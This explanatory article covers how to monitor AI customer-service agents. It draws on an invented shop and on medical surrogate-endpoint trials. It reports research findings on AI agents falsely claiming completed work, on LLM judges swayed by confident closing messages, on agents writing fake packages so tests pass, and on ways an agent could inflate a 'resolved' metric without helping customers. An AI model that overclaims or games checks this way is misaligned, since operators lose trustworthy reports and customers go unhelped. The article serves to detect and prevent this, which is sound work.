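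Commonwealth Bank of Australia relied on an activity count when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It had introduced an AI voice bot to answer the phone, and it said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologized to the staff and conceded that the jobs had not been redundant.

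The public statements do not show whose account of the call volumes was right. Even if calls did fall by 2,000, the bot might have solved those customers' problems, the customers might have given up, or it might have been a quiet month. The bank needed to know how many callers got what they rang for and how much work remained for its staff, and a fall in calls is weak evidence about both. The invented shop would make the equivalent mistake if it cut its support team because fewer tickets reached them, before checking how many customers came back within seven days.

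### What these signals are good for

Heartbeats are still worth keeping because they detect a crash in seconds, while the true resolution rate would take a week to show it. Activity counts help detect loops and runaway costs. If a typical ticket takes the shop's agent 12 tool calls, a ticket that has taken 200 is worth checking, and a hard limit on spending per ticket will limit the loss if nobody is awake. Gosmar and colleagues include states for an agent that has used up its budget or reached a model provider's usage limit, because otherwise these faults may show up only as poor answers.

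A missing heartbeat also tells an operator much more than a heartbeat that arrives, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the shop's agent fails to do its job in 2 percent of hours. In half of those hours it has crashed and the heartbeat stops, and in the other half it fails while the heartbeat continues. Suppose also that a network fault hides the heartbeat in 0.1 percent of the hours when the agent is working properly. Then:

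chance of failure if the heartbeat is missing = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 91 percent

chance of failure if the heartbeat arrives = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.98 × 0.999) ≈ 1 percent

Before checking the heartbeat, the operator would put the chance of failure at 2 percent. A missing heartbeat raises it to 91 percent, but a normal one only lowers it to 1 percent, because half of the failures never affect the heartbeat. A normal heartbeat is weaker evidence that an agent is working if the agent often fails without crashing.

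The cause of a missing heartbeat still has to be found, because the reporting may have failed rather than the agent. ASP lets the server send a separate request to a silent agent. If the agent answers, it is probably still running and only its reports have stopped.

Before release night, the shop can set a rule to withdraw version B if its heartbeats stop or its tool calls per ticket jump. If both look normal, the shop has ruled out a crash and an obvious loop, but it still needs other evidence that customers are getting their refunds before it decides to keep version B.

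## Check completion claims and automated judges against the verified state

On release night, the agent itself provides the quickest evidence that the invented shop's customers are getting refunds. Version B writes "I have refunded your order" and sets the ticket to "resolved" days before the shop can learn whether the customer came back. This claim is closer to the job than a heartbeat is, but it is an unusual surrogate because the agent under test writes the measurement, whereas a drug that lowers blood pressure doesn't record the reading. The mistake that makes a task fail can also make the report wrong. If the agent takes "request accepted" to mean that the money has moved, it will tell the customer so.

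Agents make these mistakes honestly, but training may also bias them toward overclaiming. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models to review sets of files and checked which files the agents opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. It claimed a full review in 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 percent. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look complete, and that claiming a full review stays easy when the work gets tedious. They didn't test this explanation, and they designed the tasks to bring out incomplete reviews, so the rates probably overstate the problem in easier work.

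Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but operators should probably spend most of their checking effort on claims of success.

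### How often failing agents claim success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The runs covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark's grader scored 8,146 runs as successes and 1,730 as failures.

To label the failures, Advani searched the agent's last message for set phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message included wording such as "has been processed" or "you're all set", and as an honest failure if it included "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human. Runs with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labelled ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. A manual check of 200 labels from the first two groups agreed with 91.5 percent of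 them.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

To judge how far to trust a completion claim, an operator needs the share of all claims that are false, which neither percentage gives. If the agents claimed completion in every successful run, 616 of their 8,762 claims were false, or 7 percent. Some of the 616 may be the grader's mistakes, given how many faulty tasks Kirgis and colleagues found in the original airline set.

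False successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani's second source was AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for payments, music and shopping. The agent ends each run by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8 percent) the status was "success". Because the set contains no successful runs, working out how often a success claim was false also requires the total number of such claims. Advani's appendix gives that total as 2,014 for the same agents, so 71 percent of their success claims were false. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are far weaker than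 current ones. Advani left out two other agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so their status field carried no information about quality.

Only 15 telecom failures were false successes and 79 percent were honest, which is the most interesting result for anyone designing a monitoring system. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, but in telecom the simulated customer can also act and can check the state independently. A customer who replies "still no signal" makes it hard for the agent to close the case as solved. Advani offers independent verification only as a hypothesis for the telecom result, because telecom is a single domain and its tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

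### Why LLM judges missed false successes

Advani next gave transcripts to five LLM judges and asked whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was. Those answers yield a suspicion score for each run. Advani then calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

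The best combination of judge and prompt on τ²-bench scored 0.64, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. The same judge scored 0.58 with that message included. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's own list of expected actions, so missing instructions were not the main problem.

The three judges that Advani examined reacted to tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion than runs whose closing message admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. AppWorld agents write no closing message. Advani concludes that the judges there took long, complicated sequences of calls as evidence of success, even when every call only read data and so couldn't have completed a task such as placing an order.

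The best AppWorld judge had an AUROC of only 0.54, but this is weaker evidence of poor judging than it looks, because the test set contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. A perfect judge would have called all 200 runs incomplete with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

The models Advani used as judges are also old by now. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. They tested it on reports from real developer sessions, so this is one of the few studies outside a benchmark. By their own reading, 162 of 435 reports (37 percent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The detector reached a macro-F1 of 93 percent. F1 combines the share of bad reports the detector finds with the share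 of its flags that are correct, and macro-F1 averages that score with the same score for good reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

A current model with the right records and specific instructions can therefore be a useful judge, but it still depends on what the records contain. In the incident with the unread refund queue, the agent's transcripts would have looked fine to any judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a higher error rate, with judges misclassifying 9 to 24 percent of runs by agents that operate phones. For the shop, even 9 percent would mean 900 wrong verdicts a week, enough to distort a comparison between two versions.

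### What a simple trained detector can do

Advani also trained much simpler programs on runs with known outcomes. They count the words and word pairs in a transcript, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which of them go with false success. The results depend on how far the new runs differ from the training runs:

- On a random selection of held-out runs, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.94.
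- On tasks absent from the training data, the same detector scored 0.83.
- When Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, the best result was about 0.69.

Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised that last figure to between 0.79 and 0.83. The shop would therefore need to label some of its own tickets before using such a detector, and probably more of them after the agent's style changed.

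When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of τ²-bench runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Advani contrasts this with 13 percent for the best LLM judge, but the comparison is unfair because false successes made up about 7 percent of the detector's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could catch at most about 21 percent of the false successes in its set by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and it still favors the detector, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

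The detector's AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful in practice because it comes from separating false successes from failures the agent reported as failures. An operator can already do that by reading the status field.

### What enforced checks changed

Four studies from November 2026 tried to reduce false success. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy, 2026) had four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) write code for mechanical parts, then measured the parts with a program. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control robots. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) broke the tools of agents running on Llama 3.1 (in two sizes), DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) told Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6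 Luna to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get.

| Study | False successes as a share of | Before | Measure added | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues | All attempts | 14.1% | The agent must see measurements of the final part before claiming completion | 3.2% |
| Bai and colleagues | Failed episodes | 87.5% | The system reports failed grasps and placements and retries them | 75.0% |
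| Kaynar and colleagues | Runs with a tool fault | 17.3% | A monitor checks answers against tool outputs | 10.8% |
| Matter | Runs of impossible tasks | 100% | An explicit ban on fakes, and a way to report the problem and stop | 0% |

All four are benchmarks, some with faults or impossible tasks built in, and each row has a different denominator, so the rates can't be compared across rows or applied to a deployed agent. The comparison within each row is more useful.

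For mechanical parts, the rule about when an agent may claim completion mattered more than the feedback. The strict rule required agents to measure again after changing the code. In one test, Rodrigues and colleagues gave agents the same measurements but dropped that requirement. Agents then falsely claimed success with valid-looking parts in 14 of 156 attempts, compared with 5 under the strict rule, and 68 percent of all completion claims were true instead of 96 percent. Agents under the strict rule used about 13 times as many input tokens as a single attempt with no feedback. Even under that rule, one agent saw that the hole through its bushing was 15 mm deep instead of 30, mentioned this in its final reply, and still declared the part done.

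In the robot experiments, the rate of false claims depends heavily on the denominator. In 390 simulated episodes, the agent using Claude Opus 5.5 falsely claimed completion about 96 times, which was 82 percent of its failures but 26 percent of its completion claims. For the agent using GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 71 and 22 percent. The agents made most of their false claims without taking a fresh look at the scene. Bai and colleagues also gave the last camera images to GPT-6 Astra in a new conversation. On 23 tasks where the outcome was visible, it spotted 70 percent of the Claude agent's false claims and 81 percent of the GPT agent's.

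Checking individual movements helped much less. The share of failures with a false claim in the table fell from 87.5 percent (14 of 16) before the change to 75 percent (15 of 20) after it, but only because more episodes failed. A robot can grasp and place every domino correctly and still leave a gap in the row.

Kaynar and colleagues first tried asking a language model whether an answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. They then replaced most of this check with code that searches the tools' outputs for the stated figures and recalculates totals. The new monitor helped least when a tool silently returned only part of the data. In those cases, made-up answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. One agent added up half the rows and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The total matched the rows it had received, so a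 check against those rows would miss the error, and catching it takes a separate query to the database.

In Matter's study, agents usually wrote a fake package to make the software's tests pass. Two existing set-up systems mostly recorded these runs as successes, even though one uses additional LLM agents to inspect the result. A test is weak evidence when the agent can write whatever the test checks for. Offering a way to report problems had no effect by itself. With only a clear ban, Qwen3.5-Plus still faked the package in 3 of 16 runs and kept going until the step limit in the other 13. With both the ban and a reporting tool that ended the run, neither model faked anything in 16 runs. The sample is small, but the result gives the shop a reason to keep hand-offs easy, even though the shop's endpoint counts hand-offs as failures.

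### How the shop should check claims

The shop should first list the claims the agent can make and, for each one, a record the agent can't write to. Refunds already have the nightly check against the payment ledger. For an address change, the label the warehouse prints is better evidence than the order database, which the agent edits.

Claims that need a person's judgment, such as "I have explained how to fix your kettle", call for an **audit sample**, a random selection of tasks for which the shop measures the real outcome even though a quicker signal is available. Suppose staff check 200 of the week's 8,800 completion claims and find that 156 are true. The share of true claims is 78 percent, with a margin of error of:

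1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points

The sample has to be random. A detector or an LLM judge can find additional tickets worth reading, but those tickets will contain more false claims than the rest, so including them in the sample would make the agent look worse than it is. Staff should check the records before reading the agent's closing message, which may sway them as it swayed Advani's judges.

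The shop should report the number of claims alongside the share that are true, because an agent can raise that share by making fewer claims. Rodrigues and colleagues also tested a design in which a second copy of the model checked each part. This design's claims were true 95.5 percent of the time, but it made a claim in only 57 percent of attempts and produced no more correct parts than a single attempt did.

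A new model requires a new audit. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. 80.7 percent of the stronger agent's completion claims were true, against 44.9 percent of the weaker one's, yet the weaker agent admitted failure 142 times and the stronger one never did. Suppose the shop's version B makes 9,200 claims a week, up from version A's 8,800. The dashboard would show an improvement, but if 72 percent of version B's claims are true, it completes about 6,620 tickets, down from about 6,860.

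The refund check can produce its first results the morning after release. Some genuine refunds take a day or two to reach the ledger, so the shop should compare version B's claims with version A's the same number of hours after they were made. If 90 percent of version A's promised refunds normally appear within 12 hours and only 60 percent of version B's do, the shop has good reason to withdraw version B without waiting a week for customer complaints.

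## Look for ways the agent could move the metric without doing the job

The refund check covers one kind of ticket. For much of the rest, the invented shop still judges version B partly by how many tickets the agent marks resolved. People usually defend such a metric with a correlation, such as customers coming back less often in past weeks when their tickets were marked resolved. Cancer researchers have defended a surrogate in the same way, arguing that because patients whose tumors shrink during treatment live longer, a drug that shrinks more tumors should lengthen lives. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, point out that the patients whose tumors shrink may have been stronger to begin with.

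A correlation from past weeks may not hold after a change to the agent that raises the metric. Before collecting new data, the shop can spend an afternoon working out what makes the metric rise and whether the same cause helps customers.

### Four causal reasons why surrogates fail

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets gave four causal reasons why a treatment's effect on a surrogate can differ from its effect on patients. Fleming repeated them in a talk summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). A causal path here is a chain of causes and effects from the disease to the outcome.

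| Reason | What can go wrong | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the path from the disease to the outcome | Improving the surrogate does nothing for patients | Immune cell counts in pregnant women with HIV |
| The disease has several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that the surrogate measures | The treatment looks better than it is | Antibody levels after whooping cough vaccination |
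| The treatment works through a path that the surrogate misses | A good treatment looks useless | Interferon gamma for an immune disorder |
| The treatment has effects outside the disease process | Patients get worse while the surrogate improves | Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats |

HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and pregnant women with low CD4 counts are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. A drug called interleukin-2 can raise the count. But a large amount of virus in the mother's blood causes both the low count and the transmission, so raising the count would not change the baby's risk. Fleming offers this as an illustration and cites no trial of it. The shop could make the same mistake with thank-you messages. Customers often write "thanks" after the agent solves their problem, but if version B ends every email with "Reply THANKS if you're happy", the shop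 will receive more thanks without solving more problems.

The whooping cough example comes from a Swedish trial in which every child received a vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus, and some also received one of two whooping cough vaccines. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine reduced cases by 85 percent and the SmithKline Beecham vaccine by 58 percent, compared with giving neither. But the SmithKline Beecham vaccine did better on two leading antibody measures. Fleming and Powers think the most likely explanation is that the Aventis Pasteur vaccine also provoked responses to other parts of the bacterium, which neither measure covered. Both vaccines worked, but anyone choosing between them by those antibody levels would have picked the less effective one. The shop faces the same risk when it uses a surrogate to choose between two decent versions of its agent.

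### CAST: steadier heartbeats and more deaths

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. More than 250,000 Americans a year received the drugs encainide and flecainide for this purpose before anyone had tested in a large trial whether suppressing the beats reduced deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress premature heartbeats. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed that patient's premature beats. So the drugs had already succeeded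 on the surrogate in every patient in the comparison.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but in these final counts it was about 2.4 times the placebo rate. The drugs had suppressed the mild irregular beats that doctors could record, but arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, and the trial did not establish why.

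Nonfatal events, such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were about equally common in the two groups, so doctors watching for milder trouble as an early warning would have seen nothing unusual.

CAST gives anyone who monitors an agent a reason to ask what else a change does besides moving the metric. Suppose the shop's developers notice that customers abandon address changes when the agent asks them to prove who they are, so version B skips the check. The agent closes more tickets and honest customers are pleased, but thieves can now redirect parcels. Complaints would come late because the real customer finds out only when the parcel fails to arrive. The shop could detect the problem on the first day by counting address changes made without an identity check.

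### ILLUMINATE: better cholesterol and more deaths

Statins, such as atorvastatin, lower LDL cholesterol, and trials had shown that they also reduce heart attacks and deaths. Torcetrapib was expected to lower LDL further and to raise HDL, the form of cholesterol associated with a lower risk of heart disease. Unlike statins, it blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood.

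The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin. The investigators randomly added torcetrapib or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives the results:

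| Measure | With torcetrapib (7,533 patients) | With placebo (7,534 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL after 12 months | +34.2 mg/dl | +0.5 mg/dl |
| Change in LDL after 12 months | −21.5 mg/dl | +0.9 mg/dl |
| Change in systolic blood pressure after 12 months | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Death from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years. They stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days because the torcetrapib group was doing worse.

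Nobody could say for certain how torcetrapib had caused the harm. Fleming and Powers suggest the rise in blood pressure as a possible explanation, but patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 points had a lower death rate (0.9 percent) than those with a smaller rise or none (1.5 percent). The investigators made this comparison after seeing the results, and the patients with smaller rises may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, and blocking the protein might itself be harmful. A shop that finds one plausible way for its agent to move the metric without doing the job should therefore keep looking for others.

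Fleming draws a different lesson from the trial, about what he calls *bridging*. Researchers had good evidence that cholesterol predicted the benefits of statins, and they applied it to a drug that works differently. For a monitor, this means asking whether anyone has checked the metric against the kind of change being made to the agent. Suppose the shop has edited its agent's prompt many times over a year, and the edits that raised marked resolutions also raised true ones. Version B then gets a new tool that issues store credit. Some customers who are owed a refund accept the credit and stop writing, so their tickets close and stay closed for seven days even though the shop still owes them money. The prompt edits couldn't have revealed this problem, because earlier versions couldn't issue credit.

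### The fluoride trial: denser bones that still broke

Sodium fluoride thickens bones that osteoporosis has thinned. In a four-year trial published in 1990, investigators tested whether this prevents fractures. They randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures to 75 mg of fluoride a day or a placebo, and gave everyone calcium.

Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median bone density by 35 percent in the lower spine and 12 percent in the neck of the thighbone, but lowered it by 4 percent in the shaft of a forearm bone. The fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. In the rest of the skeleton, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24.

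Only 135 of the women completed the trial, so its exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. But *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled several trials and similarly found that fluoride made the spine denser without preventing vertebral fractures, and that higher doses increased fractures elsewhere.

The new bone may have been weaker. The National Academies describe bone quality as the strength of the tissue regardless of its mass, and a density scan mostly measures mass. The trial shows that a treatment can add more of what a surrogate measures while making each unit of it less useful. It doesn't rule out bone density as a surrogate for every drug, and the FDA later qualified it for a defined use.

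The shop should ask the same about its agent's extra successes. Suppose an update leads the agent to mark 400 more tickets resolved each week. These are hard tickets that it used to pass to staff. It now answers them with a link to a help page and closes them, and the dashboard counts all 400 as resolved even though only 80 of the customers get what they needed. About 78 percent of marked tickets were truly resolved under version A, so a manager who relied on that rate might expect the update to have helped about 310 more customers.

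### The interferon trial: fewer infections without a better blood test

The three trials so far led to false hopes. A surrogate can also hide a real benefit, and that mistake is harder to notice.

Chronic granulomatous disease is an inherited disorder in which white blood cells called phagocytes can't make enough superoxide, a substance that helps them kill microbes, so patients suffer repeated serious infections. Ezekowitz, Orkin and Newburger reported in *Recombinant Interferon Gamma Augments Phagocyte Superoxide Production* that the drug interferon gamma raised superoxide production in laboratory tests on cells from patients with a variant of the disease. This suggested that the drug would work by correcting the defect, and that a blood test would show whether it had.

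According to Fleming, the planners of the main trial considered using the ability of patients' cells to kill bacteria as the endpoint. A trial that counted infections would take longer and mean giving half the patients, many of them children, three placebo injections a week. The planners still chose to count infections because they worried that the surrogate might mislead them.

*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) reports on 128 patients randomly assigned to interferon or placebo for up to a year. Serious infections, meaning those that required a hospital stay and antibiotics by injection or drip, occurred in 14 of the 63 patients on interferon (22 percent) and 30 of the 65 on placebo (46 percent). Including repeat infections, the interferon group had 20 and the placebo group had 56. Superoxide production didn't change significantly.

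The drug's US label, Amgen's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, adds that patients on placebo spent 1,493 days in hospital and those on interferon 497. It warns doctors not to use superoxide levels to judge whether a patient is responding, and says exactly how the drug works is unknown. Fleming speculates that the drug may have increased bacterial killing by an amount too small to detect, or helped antibiotics enter the cells. If the planners had relied on the blood test, they would probably have abandoned a treatment that halved the share of patients with serious infections.

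A better version of the shop's agent could also leave the metric flat. Suppose an update makes the agent tell customers when their refund will arrive. It marks the same 88 percent of tickets resolved as before, but fewer customers write back to ask about their refund, and the true resolution rate rises from 69 to 72 percent. A shop that keeps only the updates that raise the metric on its dashboard would reject this one. It would also never learn of its mistake, because customers don't complain about losing a version they never used.

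### Surrogates that have served well

Writers on surrogates have retold CAST and the fluoride trial for decades, and *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* recently did so again. These cases were memorable partly because they surprised people, so we can't use them to estimate how often surrogates fail. Someone who knew only these cases might conclude that surrogates usually fail.

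Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, is the best-known successful surrogate endpoint. It lies on the main path from infection to AIDS, and HIV drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. In 16 randomized trials of one class of these drugs, each tenfold fall in viral load by week 24 was associated with a 51 percent lower rate of AIDS or death. Even so, two treatment comparisons in those trials could show similar effects on viral load but different effects on the disease.

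In 2012 Fleming and Powers rated large and lasting reductions in viral load as only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and only in some settings. Fleming was more confident about patients with advanced disease whose virus stayed undetectable for a year than about the long-term prospects of newly infected people. The FDA has since gone further, declaring the surrogate validated after decades of use. The RPM Report's *A Milestone for Accelerated Approval* describes the agency's decision to stop using accelerated approval for HIV drugs. In August 2026 the FDA approved Gilead's new HIV tablet. One supporting trial's main endpoint was the share of patients with at least 50 copies of the virus per milliliter of blood after 48 weeks (ContagionLive, 2026).

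Blood pressure is also a well-supported surrogate, though more so for some outcomes than others. Fleming and Powers describe evidence from trials with about 500,000 patients in total, in which a treatment's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on stroke very well, on heart attacks less well and on heart failure poorly. Similarly, the shop's metric may track refunds well but the quality of advice poorly.

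Even a surrogate on the right path can also mislead if it is measured at the wrong time. Doctors treat some heart attacks with drugs that dissolve the clot and restore blood flow. In one trial, the newer drug reteplase restored good flow within 90 minutes in 60 percent of patients, compared with 45 percent for the older drug alteplase. A trial of 15,000 patients then found slightly more deaths within 30 days on reteplase (7.43 percent) than on alteplase (7.22 percent). When researchers returned to the first trial, they saw that at 30 minutes reteplase had restored good flow in fewer patients than alteplase (27 percent compared with 39 percent). Similarly, a shop that counts the tickets its agent answers by the end of the day could miss that urgent ones now wait longer in the first hour.

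For refund tickets, the payment ledger is the shop's closest equivalent to viral load. A customer can't get a refund without a change in the ledger, whichever version of the agent is running. The ledger is also very close to the outcome, which fits Fleming's remark that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". He was talking about colon cancer, where recurrence after surgery predicts survival well but comes so late that using it saves researchers only a little time.

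### A path diagram for "tickets marked resolved"

The shop can draw the path for its own metric on a whiteboard. It starts with what has to happen for a customer to get help:

the agent understands the request → it takes the right action → the records change → the customer's problem is gone → the customer doesn't return within seven days

"Ticket marked resolved" does not appear anywhere in that chain. The agent sets the mark after it acts, so the mark belongs on a side branch:

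the agent takes the right action → the agent marks the ticket resolved

Marking a case as resolved doesn't solve the customer's problem or put money in their account, just as raising a mother's CD4 count wouldn't protect her baby from HIV. The mark predicts true resolution only while the agent sets it because the problem has been solved.

Next, staff add every other arrow they can think of that leads to the mark, and every arrow from the version change to the customer that bypasses it. It helps to include the people who answer tickets, because they know the odd cases, and to ask them how they would raise the number if the shop paid them for each mark. The table gives invented examples of the paths they might list.

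| Path | Tickets marked resolved | Tickets truly resolved | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more problems | Up | Up | Payment ledger, warehouse labels |
| It closes tickets after one reply | Up | No change | Time between the last message and closing |
| It tells customers to phone instead | Up | No change or down | Phone calls from the same customers |
| It asks for so many documents that customers give up | Up | Up | Refunds owed under the policy and never paid |
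| It offers credits that the policy forbids | Up | Up | Ledger compared with the policy |
| It correctly hands over tickets it used to get wrong | Down | No change | Transcripts of hand-offs |
| It explains more clearly when refunds arrive | No change | Up | Repeat questions about refunds |
| A holiday brings many easy questions about parcels | Up | Up | Mix of ticket types |

Customers who give up and customers who receive forbidden credits would also look like successes on the true endpoint, so the shop still needs its separate counts of harm and a check for refunds it owes but hasn't paid. The holiday changes only the mix of tickets, and the shop can remove its effect on the comparison by running versions A and B in the same week on randomly chosen tickets.

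Once the list exists, the shop can find out which paths version B actually uses. Suppose staff run 500 old tickets through both versions in a test copy of the shop's systems. Version A marks 440 of them resolved and version B marks 460. Version B marks 35 tickets that version A doesn't, and version A marks 15 that version B doesn't. Staff read the 35 and sort them by path:

- In 11, version B solved a problem that version A couldn't.
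- In 13, it closed the ticket after one reply without solving anything.
- In 6, it told the customer to phone.
- In the other 5, nobody could match what happened to a path on the list.

So fewer than a third of the new marks reflect better work. The five unmatched tickets deserve the most attention, because they may point to paths that nobody thought of. Staff also need to read the 15 tickets that version B no longer marks, since some may be correct hand-offs. They should read a random selection of the tickets that both versions mark as well, because version B could do worse work on those without changing any marks. A replay is also limited because the customer in an old ticket can't react to what the new version writes.

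### Why the list is never complete

Fleming and Powers accept that careful reasoning about paths could in theory replace measurement altogether. Researchers would need to know the main paths by which the disease harms patients, how much of the treatment's intended effect the surrogate captures, and any unintended effects large enough to matter. Fleming and Powers conclude that in practice researchers can rarely know that much. CAST and ILLUMINATE support this conclusion, since the investigators still couldn't identify the harmful mechanism after the deaths had occurred.

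Operators of agents have some advantages over doctors. They can read the agent's prompt, list its tools and replay the same ticket as often as they like. If the agent has no tool for issuing credit, the shop can rule out credits for now as a way to move the metric. But an agent with a tool that sends free text might promise, threaten or mislead in ways that no list of tools would suggest. A new model also behaves in ways that nobody at the shop has recorded.

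Some paths stay hidden because their effects cancel out. Fleming points out that even if a diabetes drug reduces heart attacks by exactly the amount its effect on blood sugar predicts, it may also have helped through another route and harmed through a third. A trial measures only the net effect. If an update to the shop's agent solves 300 more refund tickets and botches 300 more address changes, the totals stay the same. Separate rates for each ticket type would reveal this, but not gains and losses that cancel out among refund tickets.

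One serious bypass is enough reason to restrict a metric, but failing to find one in an afternoon is only weak evidence that none exists. The shop should close any bypass that is easy to close. For refund tickets, it could have the ticket system, rather than the agent, set the "resolved" field once the payment ledger shows the refund. The agent could then no longer raise the metric by closing refund tickets early. It could still refund people who aren't owed anything, and the shop may have missed other bypasses, so the shop also has to measure "resolved" marks and true resolutions on the same tickets and check whether they rise and fall together.

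## Test the metric within a single comparison

The invented shop runs versions A and B side by side for two weeks to check whether marks and true resolutions move together. A program randomly assigns each new ticket to one version, and each version handles 10,000. The shop then waits seven days to see which customers return. It then has the version, the mark and the outcome for every ticket. The medical equivalent is a trial that records both the surrogate and the true endpoint for every patient. Statisticians have argued since 1989 about what such a trial can establish.

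### Prentice's definition and criteria

The argument began when the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Under this definition, a drug that affects either one must affect both.

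Statisticians check this definition with four criteria. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. f(T | Z) is the distribution of the true endpoint among patients who received treatment Z.

- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the true endpoint.
- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
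- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): if you already know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome.

The last criterion matters most. Prentice wrote that a surrogate must "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint, so we can call it the capture criterion. If it holds, a customer whose ticket the agent marked resolved is equally likely to have really got help whichever version of the agent handled the ticket.

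A little algebra shows why this matters. Let *m* be the share of marked tickets that are truly resolved and *u* the share of unmarked tickets that are. Then for either version:

share truly resolved = *u* + (*m* − *u*) × share marked

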